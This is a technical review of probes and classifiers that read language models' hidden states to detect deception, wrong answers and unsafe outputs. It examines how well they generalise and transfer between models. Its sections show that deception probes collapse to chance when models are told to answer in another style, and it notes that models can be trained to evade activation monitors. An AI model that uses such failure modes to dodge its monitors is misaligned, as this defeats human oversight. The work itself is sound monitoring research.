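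Natarajan and colleagues then tested whether different kinds of deception need different probes. They wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. Using the probe that did best on validation data raised the average AUROC over the ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

The higher figure is too optimistic because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the same test data. The probe that scored best on one half of a dataset was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial data for each type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only eight. Matching a probe to a known threat therefore seems to help, but less reliably than the average gain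 suggests.

The largest gain, from an AUROC of 0.374 to 0.697, was on a dataset in which the model faces pressure to lie about facts it knows. At 0.374, the standard probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies, so reversing its scores would have given 0.626. But an operator would need labelled examples of that kind of deception to know to reverse them.

Another result from Natarajan and colleagues also supports working on training data before architecture. They trained linear probes on part of each test dataset, using the same layer, and these scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some probes may have relied on cues specific to a dataset, and several datasets are small. Still, one layer clearly held enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses in those nine datasets, so a more complex classifier could have added very little there. Similarly,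 in CLAP's results on wrong answers, adding sampled responses to the training data helped much more than changing the classifier.

All 2,000 probes were linear and each read one layer, so the experiment doesn't test whether a classifier that reads every layer and token would work better with poorly matched training data. Meyoyan and Del Corro's largest classifier lost the least performance when they moved it to a new dataset, which is some reason to think its architecture could help with transfer.

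## What do the test scores show, and do they hold on new data?

Activation classifiers often score well on new examples that resemble their training data. Their scores tend to fall, sometimes to chance level, when the task, the writing style or the source of the prompts changes. Scores might fall less for a classifier that reads every layer and token than for a linear probe, but the main test of ACT-ViT on new data doesn't include a linear probe for comparison.

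### What a fair test needs

A classifier that reads the whole grid should have to beat the best single-layer probe. Researchers should choose that probe's layer and pooling method on validation data, as carefully as they choose the new classifier's settings. The CLAP experiments showed that a probe fixed at the last layer is too easy to beat.

A fair test also needs both a weak and a strong text-only baseline. If a word-count classifier does well, the labels can be predicted largely from the dataset's vocabulary. If a capable language model that reads the text does as well as the probe, the hidden states add little accuracy, although the probe may still be worth using because it takes less compute to run.

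Both classifiers should learn from the same examples, unlike the jointly trained ACT-ViT and the linear probes it was compared with.

Researchers should also train each classifier several times with different random seeds, because many of the reported gains are only 0.01 or 0.02. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.01. Comparing two classifiers on the same answers cancels part of this error, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on the random seed.

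The last requirement is to report how many harmful cases the classifier detects at a fixed, low false positive rate. AUROC doesn't provide this information.

### Why AUROC alone misleads

Three classifiers can all have an AUROC of 0.95 and still be very different in use.

| How the scores are distributed | AUROC | Harmful texts detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of harmless texts outscore every harmful text, and the rest score below all of them | 0.95 | 0% |
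| Both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread | 0.95 | 50% |
| 90% of harmful texts outscore every harmless text, and the rest score like harmless ones | 0.95 | 90% |

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would flag a third of ordinary traffic, but an operator only cares about the strictest ones. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage test, for example, probes with similar AUROCs often detected very different shares of sabotage steps.

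Even a false positive rate of 1% can be too high when harmful texts are rare. Suppose one text in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier detects 90% of harmful texts while flagging 1% of harmless ones. A million texts include 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier flags 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless texts. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged texts, or about 0.9%, are harmful.

In general, if a share π of texts is harmful, the classifier detects a share t of them, and its false positive rate is f, then

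share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For half of the flags in this example to be right, f would have to be over a hundred times lower, at about 0.009%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a researcher would need to see no false alarms in about 33,000 harmless texts. Many test sets in this field have a few hundred or a few thousand examples, so they can't show whether a classifier would be usable on traffic where harm is this rare.

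### Near-perfect scores that depended on style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether high scores survive a change of writing style. The tests used four of Google's open Gemma 3 models, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt asking for honest answers and once with a prompt asking for false ones. For each model, Kumar trained a linear probe to distinguish the two sets of answers, using the hidden state at the last token of the answer from the best layer.

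The text-only baseline was a classifier based on TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to common ones. Kumar reports the probe's lead over this baseline, so the baseline's approximate score is the probe's score minus that lead.

Kumar tested the probes under a change of style by telling the models to answer like a pirate, Shakespeare, a five-year-old, a formal academic, a slang user, a robot, a poet or a sarcastic person. He collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each style and applied the probes without retraining them. The table gives the AUROCs.

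| | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, ordinary style | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Word-frequency baseline, ordinary style | 0.557 | 0.552 | 0.486 | 0.478 |
| Probe, average of eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| Probe, worst style | 0.499 (pirate) | 0.542 (robotic) | 0.566 (sarcastic) | 0.429 (robotic) |
| Probe, best style | 0.820 (academic) | 0.865 (Shakespeare) | 0.672 (pirate) | 0.544 (pirate) |

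On the largest model, the probe went from perfect to useless when the system prompt asked for a different tone. An ordinary developer might add such an instruction to a product without intending to attack the probe. In experiments, researchers have also trained models to evade activation monitors.

The gap between the probe and the word-frequency baseline grew with model size only because the baseline fell below 0.5. The probe was already near 1.0 on the smallest model. Kumar takes this growth as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways that are less visible in the text, but acknowledges that a baseline below 0.5 inflates the gap. One possible cause of the low baseline is that the honest and deceptive answers to a question share many words. If one answer was in the training data and the other in the test data, a word-counting classifier would tend to give the test answer the wrong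 label. Counting words is also a weak way to spot a false answer, so the comparison doesn't show that a probe beats a good text classifier.

The probe also scored well on examples where the model didn't lie. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model's response still contained the correct answer. The probe classified these as well as the rest, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 on the 4B model and 0.998 and 1.000 on the 27B model. The check for a successful lie was crude, and once counted a response as a lie because it said "World War II" instead of "WWII". Still, the simplest explanation is that the probe detected the instruction to lie rather than the lies themselves, much as the system prompt shaped what Natarajan and colleagues' probes learned. Kumar notes that such a probe could still be useful for detecting when a model has been told to deceive.

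### Was the training data or the layer to blame?

Kumar then trained new probes on ordinary answers plus answers in four of the eight styles, and tested them on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. He concludes that the collapse on the largest model was due entirely to narrow training data.

His own control casts doubt on this. Probes trained only on ordinary answers did far better in the new experiment than they had before. The table gives the average AUROC on the same four styles: Shakespeare, childlike, slang and sarcastic.

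| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, trained on ordinary answers | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| New experiment, trained on ordinary answers | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| New experiment, trained on ordinary answers and four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Kumar attributes the difference for the 27B model to the new experiment using layer 34 instead of layer 27. If so, changing the layer accounts for 0.436 of the total improvement of 0.498, and adding styles to the training data accounts for only 0.062. But the 4B probe also improved by 0.138 between the two experiments, and Kumar doesn't report a change of layer for that model, so something else may have changed as well.

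If the layer is responsible, ordinary validation data couldn't have shown that. Every layer beyond the first 30% of the network had an AUROC above 0.996 on the ordinary answers, so layers 27 and 34 looked equally good. A classifier that reads all the layers avoids the choice, but it might still put most of its weight on layers that fail under a change of style, because nothing in its training data penalises that. Kumar tested only single-layer probes, so we don't know whether this happens.

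Transfer between types of deception was also poor. On the 27B model, the probe trained on false answers to factual questions scored 0.460 on role-playing scenarios and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's beliefs, where its ranking was nearly reversed. Some transfers worked better, such as on the 4B model, where the probe trained on role-playing scored 0.874 on the answers to factual questions and 0.854 on those that contradicted its beliefs.

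Kumar reports that retraining the probes at the best layer for the target data didn't help. This result is less reliable than it looks because his scores for the 27B model are inconsistent. He gives an average transfer score of 0.602 before retraining in that analysis, but the individual transfer scores he reports average 0.418.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

A classifier that appears to detect harmful requests may partly be detecting how they are written. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in a method that measures a model's uncertainty at many positions in the grid of layers and tokens.

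They used the logit lens, which multiplies a hidden state from an intermediate layer by the matrix the model normally applies only after its last layer. This gives a probability for every next token, as if the model had stopped at that layer. The entropy of those probabilities measures how uncertain the prediction is. It is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if every token is equally likely.

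Nikolenko and colleagues computed this entropy for every token of a prompt at eight evenly spaced layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. They then summarised each layer's values with simple statistics, such as their mean and Kendall's τ, which measures whether the values tend to rise or fall through the prompt:

τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / all pairs

If four tokens have entropies of 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, one of the six pairs rises and five fall, so τ = (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67.

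The mean and variance of the entropy did little to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but trend measures such as τ separated them much better. The signal was strongest in the intermediate layers and weaker at the last one. Entropy tended to fall over the course of a harmful prompt in Llama and Qwen, but tended to rise in Gemma. The method doesn't train a classifier, but it needs some labelled prompts to determine the direction of the trend for each model.

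Most of the harmless prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations, and from the harmless part of WildJailbreak. Nikolenko and colleagues also used harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in style and were harder to separate from them. This suggests that part of the signal came from the style or format of a request. Operators need a detector to work on such prompts, because innocent questions about dangerous subjects are a likely source of false alarms.

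Nikolenko and colleagues describe their work as a diagnostic analysis, not a finished detector. They didn't check whether the harmful prompts got harmful answers. A trained classifier that reads the whole grid of layers and tokens could pick up differences in style far more easily, so it is even more important to test it on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### Control tasks

A control task measures how much a probe can learn on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method for probes that predict parts of speech. Its control task randomly gives each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags used for parts of speech. If "dog" gets tag 17, every "dog" in the training and test data has tag 17. Because the tags are random, a language model's activations should not encode them, so the probe can only succeed by recognising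 each word and memorising its tag.

A control task differs from shuffling the labels of individual training examples, which Azaria and Mitchell did. A probe that memorises shuffled labels does no better than chance on new examples. In a control task, the random tags also apply to new sentences, so memorising them raises the test score.

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model that isn't a transformer.

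| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units, 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear and nonlinear probes do equally well on the real tags, but the nonlinear probe is much better at memorising random ones. Dropout, which ACT-ViT also uses, didn't make the nonlinear probe more selective, but cutting the probe's hidden layer to 10 units did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

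Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise their usual tags.

### Should a probe be simple or expressive?

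Researchers who prefer simple probes usually want to know what information is easy to extract from a model's hidden states. If a probe can compute almost anything from its input, its success is weak evidence about the model. Those who prefer expressive probes argue that a model may encode useful properties in a nonlinear form, which a linear probe would miss.

Control tasks haven't settled the argument, partly because researchers disagree about what these tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best classifier for a control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, and it's unclear why a good probe for real language should be bad at memorising.

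*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Hidden states contain the identity of each word, so they can help with a task that depends only on word identity, even if its tags are random. The paper's method, which uses prompts to extract information from a model, reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 percentage points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method tested by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but a separate test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

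*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, based on how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that has to memorise many separate cases needs more bits than one that finds a simple rule, even if both are equally accurate. The paper reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't need careful tuning of probe size.

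Most of this dispute is about interpreting language models. An operator who monitors one can use any classifier that keeps working on new requests, and mainly needs to know whether the classifier relies on topics or phrases that happen to go with the labels in its training data. A useful control would give each topic a random label, train the classifier on those labels, and test it on new texts about the same topics. A high score would show that the classifier could use topic as a shortcut. Researchers would still have to test it on new topics to find out whether it does so with the real labels.

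Meyoyan and Del Corro's ToxicChat results show that less flexible classifiers don't always transfer better. On ordinary answers, extra flexibility made little difference. Kumar's nonlinear probes scored within about 0.001 of his linear ones, though there was almost no room for improvement.

A probe on the direction in which the hidden states vary most scored only 0.609 to 0.804, while Kumar's linear probes scored at least 0.998. The direction with the most variation therefore isn't the one that best separates the two kinds of answer. Kumar also argues from the lower scores that deception can't lie along a single direction, but this doesn't follow, because an ordinary linear probe uses only a single direction, given by its weights w.

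### How ACT-ViT did on an unseen dataset

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained ACT-ViT on 14 of their 15 combinations of model and dataset, then tested it on the remaining one without further training. They did this 15 times, leaving out a different combination each time. ACT-ViT had a higher AUROC than the best method based on output probabilities in 13 of the 15 cases. The largest gain was 0.37, for Mistral on IMDB. ACT-MLP, the plain neural network given the same input, did worse than ACT-ViT every time.

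The held-out dataset was new only for the model being tested. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues left out Mistral's answers on IMDB, the answers of Llama and Qwen on IMDB stayed in the training data. The shared backbone could therefore learn from those two models what a wrong answer about a film review looks like, while Mistral's adapter learned from its four other datasets. This result is useful to an operator who has other models' labelled answers for a task, but it doesn't show how ACT-ViT would do on a task with no labelled answers. Testing that would require leaving out the dataset for all three models.

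The probability-based baselines are also weak, because they combine the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Orgad and colleagues found that such methods often work much better when they use only the tokens of the exact answer. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct on three datasets. The first two columns come from Bar-Shalom and colleagues, and the third comes from Orgad and colleagues, who used their own set of responses.

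| Dataset | Best baseline in the ACT-ViT test | Linear probe trained on the dataset | Lowest logit among the exact answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Movies | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| IMDB | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a token's probability. On IMDB, a method that needs no training scores 0.87 if it uses the right token. ACT-ViT's gain of 0.37 over a weaker baseline puts it at about 0.94, so it would lead the untrained method by about 0.07. Finding the exact answer should also be easy on IMDB, because the answer is one of two labels. On open questions, finding it takes an extra step, which ACT-ViT avoids.

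### The missing baseline

Bar-Shalom and colleagues didn't compare ACT-ViT with linear probes in this test. They write that applying a classifier to a new dataset in this way is "fundamentally not possible with standard probing methods". That is true only of using data from other models. A linear probe trained on Mistral's answers to HotpotQA can read Mistral's answers to TriviaQA without any changes, because both have the same features. Researchers could also train one probe on all four of Mistral's remaining datasets.

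Orgad and colleagues had already trained linear probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above 0.5, so some of the signal carried over, but the probes rarely beat the logit-based method at the exact answer tokens. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that require similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which all depend on recalling facts, and among three tasks that require common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model has several signals for truth, each tied to particular skills, rather than one general signal.

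These tests favored the probes in two ways. Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset. They also reported the higher of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a probe that ranked answers in reverse still got credit. An operator would need labels from the new task to make either choice.

Linear probes might still have done well in the ACT-ViT test. Orgad and colleagues trained each probe on only one dataset, and they suggest that more diverse training data might improve transfer. They also used a stronger baseline than the ACT-ViT test did, so a probe that fails to beat 0.75 on TriviaQA could still easily beat ACT-ViT's baseline of 0.63. Four of the five datasets in the ACT-ViT experiments are question-answering tasks, and three of those four are among the datasets where Orgad and colleagues found successful transfer.

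ACT-ViT generalizes to a dataset that is new for the monitored model, but we don't know whether it generalizes better than a linear probe trained on the same model's other datasets.

### Adapting to a new dataset with few labels

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested ACT-ViT with a small number of labels from the new dataset. They took the version trained on the other 14 combinations, froze its backbone and continued training only the adapter. For Mistral on HotpotQA, 1,000 training examples were enough to beat a linear probe trained on all 10,000. ACT-ViT's advantage over a probe trained on the same number of target examples was larger when there were fewer examples.

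This could save an operator a lot of labelling, but only if the backbone's training data is already labelled. ACT-ViT had trained on about 140,000 examples before training on the 1,000 new ones, while the linear probe had no earlier training. ACT-ViT's earlier examples included 40,000 from Mistral's answers to other datasets and 20,000 from the other two models' answers to HotpotQA. A fairer comparison would use a probe trained first on those 40,000 Mistral examples and then on the same 1,000.

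It's also unclear how well the competing linear probe performed. Bar-Shalom and colleagues list the best linear probe for Mistral on HotpotQA at 0.799 in one table and 0.827 in another, apparently because they chose the token position on validation data for the first and by test score for the second. That 0.028 difference is larger than the separately trained ACT-ViT's average gain over linear probes.

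## Can a classifier trained on one model monitor another?

A probe trained on one model and used unchanged on another usually does little better than chance, even if both models have the same number of layers and features. Two methods can transfer a probe using only unlabelled text and keep most of its accuracy on many tasks, although one of them sometimes fails completely. An operator can also adapt ACT-ViT to a new model, but this requires labelled answers from that model and works barely better than training ACT-ViT from scratch on the same answers.

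### Why a probe doesn't carry over

A linear probe trained on Llama-3-8B's hidden states, which have 4,096 dimensions, can't be applied to Qwen2.5-7B's, which have 3,584. Llama also has 32 layers and Qwen has 28, so it isn't obvious which of Qwen's layers corresponds to Llama's layer 14, for example.

The order and orientation of a model's features are arbitrary, so matching sizes wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a tiny model has two features and computes its output as twice the first plus the second. A probe detects wrong answers by subtracting the second feature from the first. The table shows one wrong and one correct answer in three versions of this model. The second swaps the features and the third rotates them by a quarter-turn, and both change the output weights to keep the output the same.

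| Version | Output weights | Hidden state, wrong answer | Hidden state, correct answer | Outputs | Probe scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 7 and 5 | 2 and −2 |
| Swapped | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | 7 and 5 | −2 and 2 |
| Rotated | (−1, 2) | (−1, 3) | (−3, 1) | 7 and 5 | −4 and −4 |

All three versions produce the same outputs, but the probe ranks the two answers in reverse order after the swap and can't distinguish them after the rotation.

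Bar-Shalom and colleagues show that the swap also works in a transformer. If you reorder the outputs of the weights that write to the residual stream and the inputs of the weights that read from it in the same way, the two changes cancel. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to have the same order. They may also have learned different features, which reordering would not fix.

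In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) transferred linear probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 features. On multiple-choice questions, the transferred probes had an average AUROC of 0.480, compared with 0.966 for probes used on the model they were trained on. The transferred probes' scores on individual tasks ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, roughly what one would expect from directions that mean nothing in the new model.

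### What does it mean for a classifier to transfer?

An operator who switches models may have labelled data from the new model, only unlabelled data, or none. A claim that a classifier transfers means something different in each case.

With no data, the operator has to run the old classifier unchanged. The Llama and Mistral probes failed when used this way. Reusing a classifier unchanged is more realistic for an updated version of the same model, because fine-tuning starts from the existing features. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples that taught them to refuse unsafe requests. They then tested probes that had been trained before the update to separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones that resemble them. Probes that used their method, described below, lost less accuracy than standard probes.

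The operator can run the new model on unlabelled texts and learn how its hidden states correspond to the old model's. This takes little effort because nobody has to judge whether an answer is right or harmful.

An operator with labelled data could train a new probe, so a transferred classifier is useful only if it beats that probe or needs fewer labels.

Another option is to keep the old model and run it on the new model's responses, as Obeso and colleagues did in their experiment. This requires an extra model run for every response.

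### Linear adapters

ACT-ViT has a separate linear adapter for each monitored model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues hypothesise that a linear map is enough to make the models approximately comparable, even if they differ in architecture, training data and starting weights. They draw on earlier proposals that language models converge on similar representations as they improve.

If a linear map related two models exactly, so that h_new = M h_old for some invertible matrix M, every linear probe would have an exact counterpart in the new model:

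w·h_old = w′·h_new, where w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀ w

In the two-feature example, the original probe has weights (1, −1). The equivalent probe has weights (−1, 1) in the swapped model and (1, 1) in the rotated model, and both give the original scores of 2 and −2.

The difficulty is finding w′. An operator with labels can fit it directly, which is the same as training a new probe. An adapter W followed by a fixed linear classifier v doesn't add anything to this, because

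v·(W h) = (Wᵀ v)·h

is just another linear probe. The adapter can only help if the fixed part does more than a weighted sum, as ACT-ViT's backbone does when it combines layers and tokens.

ACT-ViT also max-pools the layers before the adapter, which limits the differences the adapter can correct. This pooling is harmless in the one case Bar-Shalom and colleagues analyse, where two models differ only in the order of their features, because a feature's maximum doesn't depend on its position.

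A rotation, by contrast, can change which texts max-pooling maps to the same vector. Suppose that in the original model one text has hidden states (3, 1) and (1, 3) at two neighbouring layers, and another has (3, 3) at both. Max-pooling turns both texts into (3, 3). If the hidden states are rotated 90° counterclockwise, pooling gives (−1, 3) for the first text and (−3, 3) for the second. A backbone trained on the rotated model could learn to use this difference, but no adapter could recover it from the original model's pooled vectors, which are identical. Averaging the layers would avoid the problem, because rotating the average gives the same result as averaging the rotated vectors.

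### ACT-ViT on a model it hasn't seen

To test ACT-ViT on a new model, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on two of their three models, using all five datasets. They then froze the backbone and trained a new adapter for the third model on each dataset separately. They repeated this with each model held out in turn, for 15 cases in total.

This version of ACT-ViT beat the best linear probe and the best method based on output probabilities in 13 of the 15 cases. The exceptions were Mistral on IMDB, where it trailed the probe by 0.0003, and Llama on Movies, where it trailed by 0.013. The average gain over the probe was 0.035 for Qwen, 0.021 for Mistral and 0.007 for Llama.

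The new adapter was trained on labelled answers from the held-out model, so the fairest comparison is with an ACT-ViT trained from scratch on the same answers.

| Classifier | Average AUROC over 15 cases |
|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 0.826 |
| ACT-ViT, trained from scratch on the new model's answers | 0.844 |
| ACT-ViT, backbone from two other models and a new adapter | 0.847 |
| ACT-ViT, trained jointly on all three models | 0.855 |

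Using a backbone trained on other models adds only 0.003 on average, and it does worse than training from scratch in six of the 15 cases. Training from scratch therefore achieves almost all of the gain over the probe without any data from other models.

A reused backbone should help more when labels are scarce, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested small training sets only for new datasets, not for new models. They also don't report a control in which the frozen backbone has random weights. Such a control would be useful because the adapter for Mistral or Llama has 128 times as many weights as a linear probe and might learn a lot without a trained backbone.

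For Qwen, the results mistakenly list the probability-based baseline as exactly 0.50 on every dataset, while the paper's main results give 0.674 to 0.748 for the best such method. The error doesn't affect the count of 13, because the linear probe scores higher than both sets of figures and is still the strongest baseline.

### Relative representations

Bakker and Louizos avoid training anything for the new model. They describe each text by its similarity to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors, an idea that Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023 to connect separately trained networks. The method has four steps:

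1. Choose several hundred anchor prompts from the training data.
2. Run every model on the anchors once and record their hidden states.
3. For each new text, compute the angle between its hidden state and that of each anchor.
4. Train a linear probe on this list of angles instead of on the hidden state.

The angle between a text x and an anchor a is

arccos( h(x)·h(a) / (|h(x)| |h(a)|) )

where |h| is the length of the vector h. With 300 anchors, each text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. The probe can then read any model that has processed the same anchors.

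In the two-feature example, let the anchors have hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1). The wrong answer, (3, 1), is 18.4° from the first anchor and 71.6° from the second. These angles are reversed for the correct answer. In the rotated model, the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the wrong answer becomes (−1, 3), but the angles stay the same. A probe that subtracts the first angle from the second scores the wrong answer at about 53 and the correct one at about −53 in all three versions of the model.

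Angles stay the same under a rotation, a reordering or a uniform change of scale, but not under every linear map. If another model doubled the first feature, the same probe would give 71 and −23. A linear adapter could undo the doubling. Relative representations therefore require the angles between texts to be similar across models, which is a stronger assumption than adapters need.

The main version of the method concatenates the hidden states from all layers before computing the angles, which removes the need to match layers between models. Bakker and Louizos don't rescale the layers, so those with longer hidden states have more influence on the angle. A layer whose hidden states are ten times as long as another's has a hundred times as much influence.

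Reading all the layers doesn't make the probes clearly more accurate. When Bakker and Louizos applied probes to a new model and a new trivia dataset at once, the average AUROC was 0.861 whether the probes read all layers or just one at a matching relative depth in each model. They found a similar result without anchors or transfer. A linear probe on all layers beat one at 80% of the model's depth by only 0.003 on average with the best of three regularisation settings, and lost by the same amount with the worst.

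### How much accuracy do the probes keep?

Bakker and Louizos tested three kinds of task:

- **Trivia:** The probe reads the last token of a multiple-choice question, just before the model answers, and predicts which option is correct.
- **Safety:** The monitored model responds to a prompt, and the probe predicts whether Llama Guard, a separate text classifier, will label the response unsafe.
- **Mathematics:** The probe reads the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

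The trivia and safety tests used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The mathematics test used four models with 4 to 12 billion. For a new model, Bakker and Louizos chose the probe that transferred best among the other models, for which they had labels. The table gives AUROCs, and its trivia results are for questions with two answer options.

| Task | Standard probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
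|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Giving a probe angles instead of the hidden state only slightly reduces its performance on the model it was trained on, and improves performance on mathematics. In the mathematics test, a probe trained on another model does as well as a standard probe trained on the monitored model.

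Bakker and Louizos report that the transferred probes keep at least 85% of the same-model AUROC above chance. That figure is an average within each kind of task, and on the two-option TruthfulQA questions the probes keep only 59%.

The trivia scores are also weaker evidence of error detection than they appear. The probes are scored on identifying the correct option, which the monitored models themselves choose for 95.8% of the SciQ questions. A probe that only detected which option the model was about to choose would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.96 without detecting any errors. On TruthfulQA, where the models are right 68.8% of the time, such a probe would score about 0.69, not far below the transferred probes' 0.731. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the average score of the probes transferred to it is 0.976. Bakker and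 Louizos take this to mean that transfer is less reliable for models that do badly on the task. The correlation would also be expected if the probes mostly detect the model's choice.

For mathematics, a probe could succeed by recognising hard problems, which tend to be hard for every model. A classifier that reads only the text could do this too, and it would work on a new model without any alignment between the models' activations. Bakker and Louizos don't include a text-only classifier in their comparison.

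The safety losses are larger at a stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of 10%, recall on BeaverTails falls from 82% for a same-model anchored probe to 64% for a transferred one, and recall on Toxic-chat falls from 66% to 53%. The BeaverTails figures are uncertain because under 7% of responses are unsafe for most of the models, which leaves at most about 13 unsafe responses in a test set of 200.

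### When the prompt or the dataset changes as well

Bakker and Louizos trained their trivia probes with one prompt format and tested them with a much shorter one. Averaged over six trivia tasks, the AUROC of same-model anchored probes fell from 0.937 to 0.856. Transferred probes started at 0.896 and changed by only about 0.011, so they did better than the model's own probes on the shorter prompt. This is possibly because a same-model probe relies partly on features specific to that model and prompt, while a probe that works on another model can't depend on them. Bakker and Louizos offer this explanation tentatively, since they tested just one family of prompt changes.

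Anchored probes can also work when both the model and the dataset change. Anchored probes trained on MATH problems had an AUROC of 0.705 when tested with a new model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A standard probe tested on GSM8K with its original model scored 0.630. The safety results were less consistent. With both the model and the dataset changed, probes scored 0.796 from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails but only 0.651 in the other direction.

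The method doesn't need a precise match between anchors. In one safety experiment, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which and matched them between models using only the distances among them. They recovered 20.7% of the matches (chance was 0.16%), but the probes kept more than 90% of their AUROC. This suggests that the probes depend mostly on broad similarities, such as topic, rather than on individual anchors.

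### Where relative representations fail

The poor TruthfulQA average comes mainly from one model, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on it, although a probe trained on the model itself did well. The table compares other results for new models with the AUROC of an anchored probe trained on the same model.

| New model | Task | Trained on the new model | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
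| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU, probe from a 1B model | 0.960 | 0.948 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU, probe from a 70B model | 0.682 | 0.505 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Toxic-chat | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Toxic-chat | 0.869 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Toxic-chat | 0.731 | 0.669 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-500 | about 0.79 | 0.524 |

The first two rows show that transfer can work in one direction and fail in the other. An operator could train a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model and use it on a model 70 times as large with almost no loss in performance, at least for this task. A probe trained on the larger model does no better than guessing on the smaller one.

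The mathematics failure on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is harder to explain, because the model is capable, a probe trained on it works, and transferred trivia probes also work well on it. GPT-OSS activates only some of its parameters for each token, which Bakker and Louizos suggest may contribute. Another possible cause is that GPT-OSS ran with its reasoning mode on, so its first 128 tokens may look quite different from the start of an ordinary worked solution.

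### Transferring the multilinear method

LOTUS's 896 features aren't comparable between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, because it learns its compression separately for each model, and the compressed features can differ in sign, order and rotation. Sharma and colleagues align them as follows:

1. Collect unlabelled responses from the new model and compute their 896 features from its hidden states.
2. Have the old model read the same prompts and responses, and compute its own 896 features for each.
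3. Fit a linear map from the new model's features to the old model's, using ridge regression, which penalises large weights.
4. For each new response, apply the map to the new model's features and pass the result to the old model's classifier.

The old model is needed only for step 2, so it doesn't have to run alongside the new one in deployment. The table gives AUROCs for both directions of transfer.

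| Direction | Dataset | Trained on the new model | Transferred with alignment | Transferred without alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama | TruthfulQA | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.637 |
| Qwen to Llama | TyDiQA-GP | 0.825 | 0.773 | 0.488 |
| Llama to Qwen | TruthfulQA | 0.878 | 0.829 | 0.581 |
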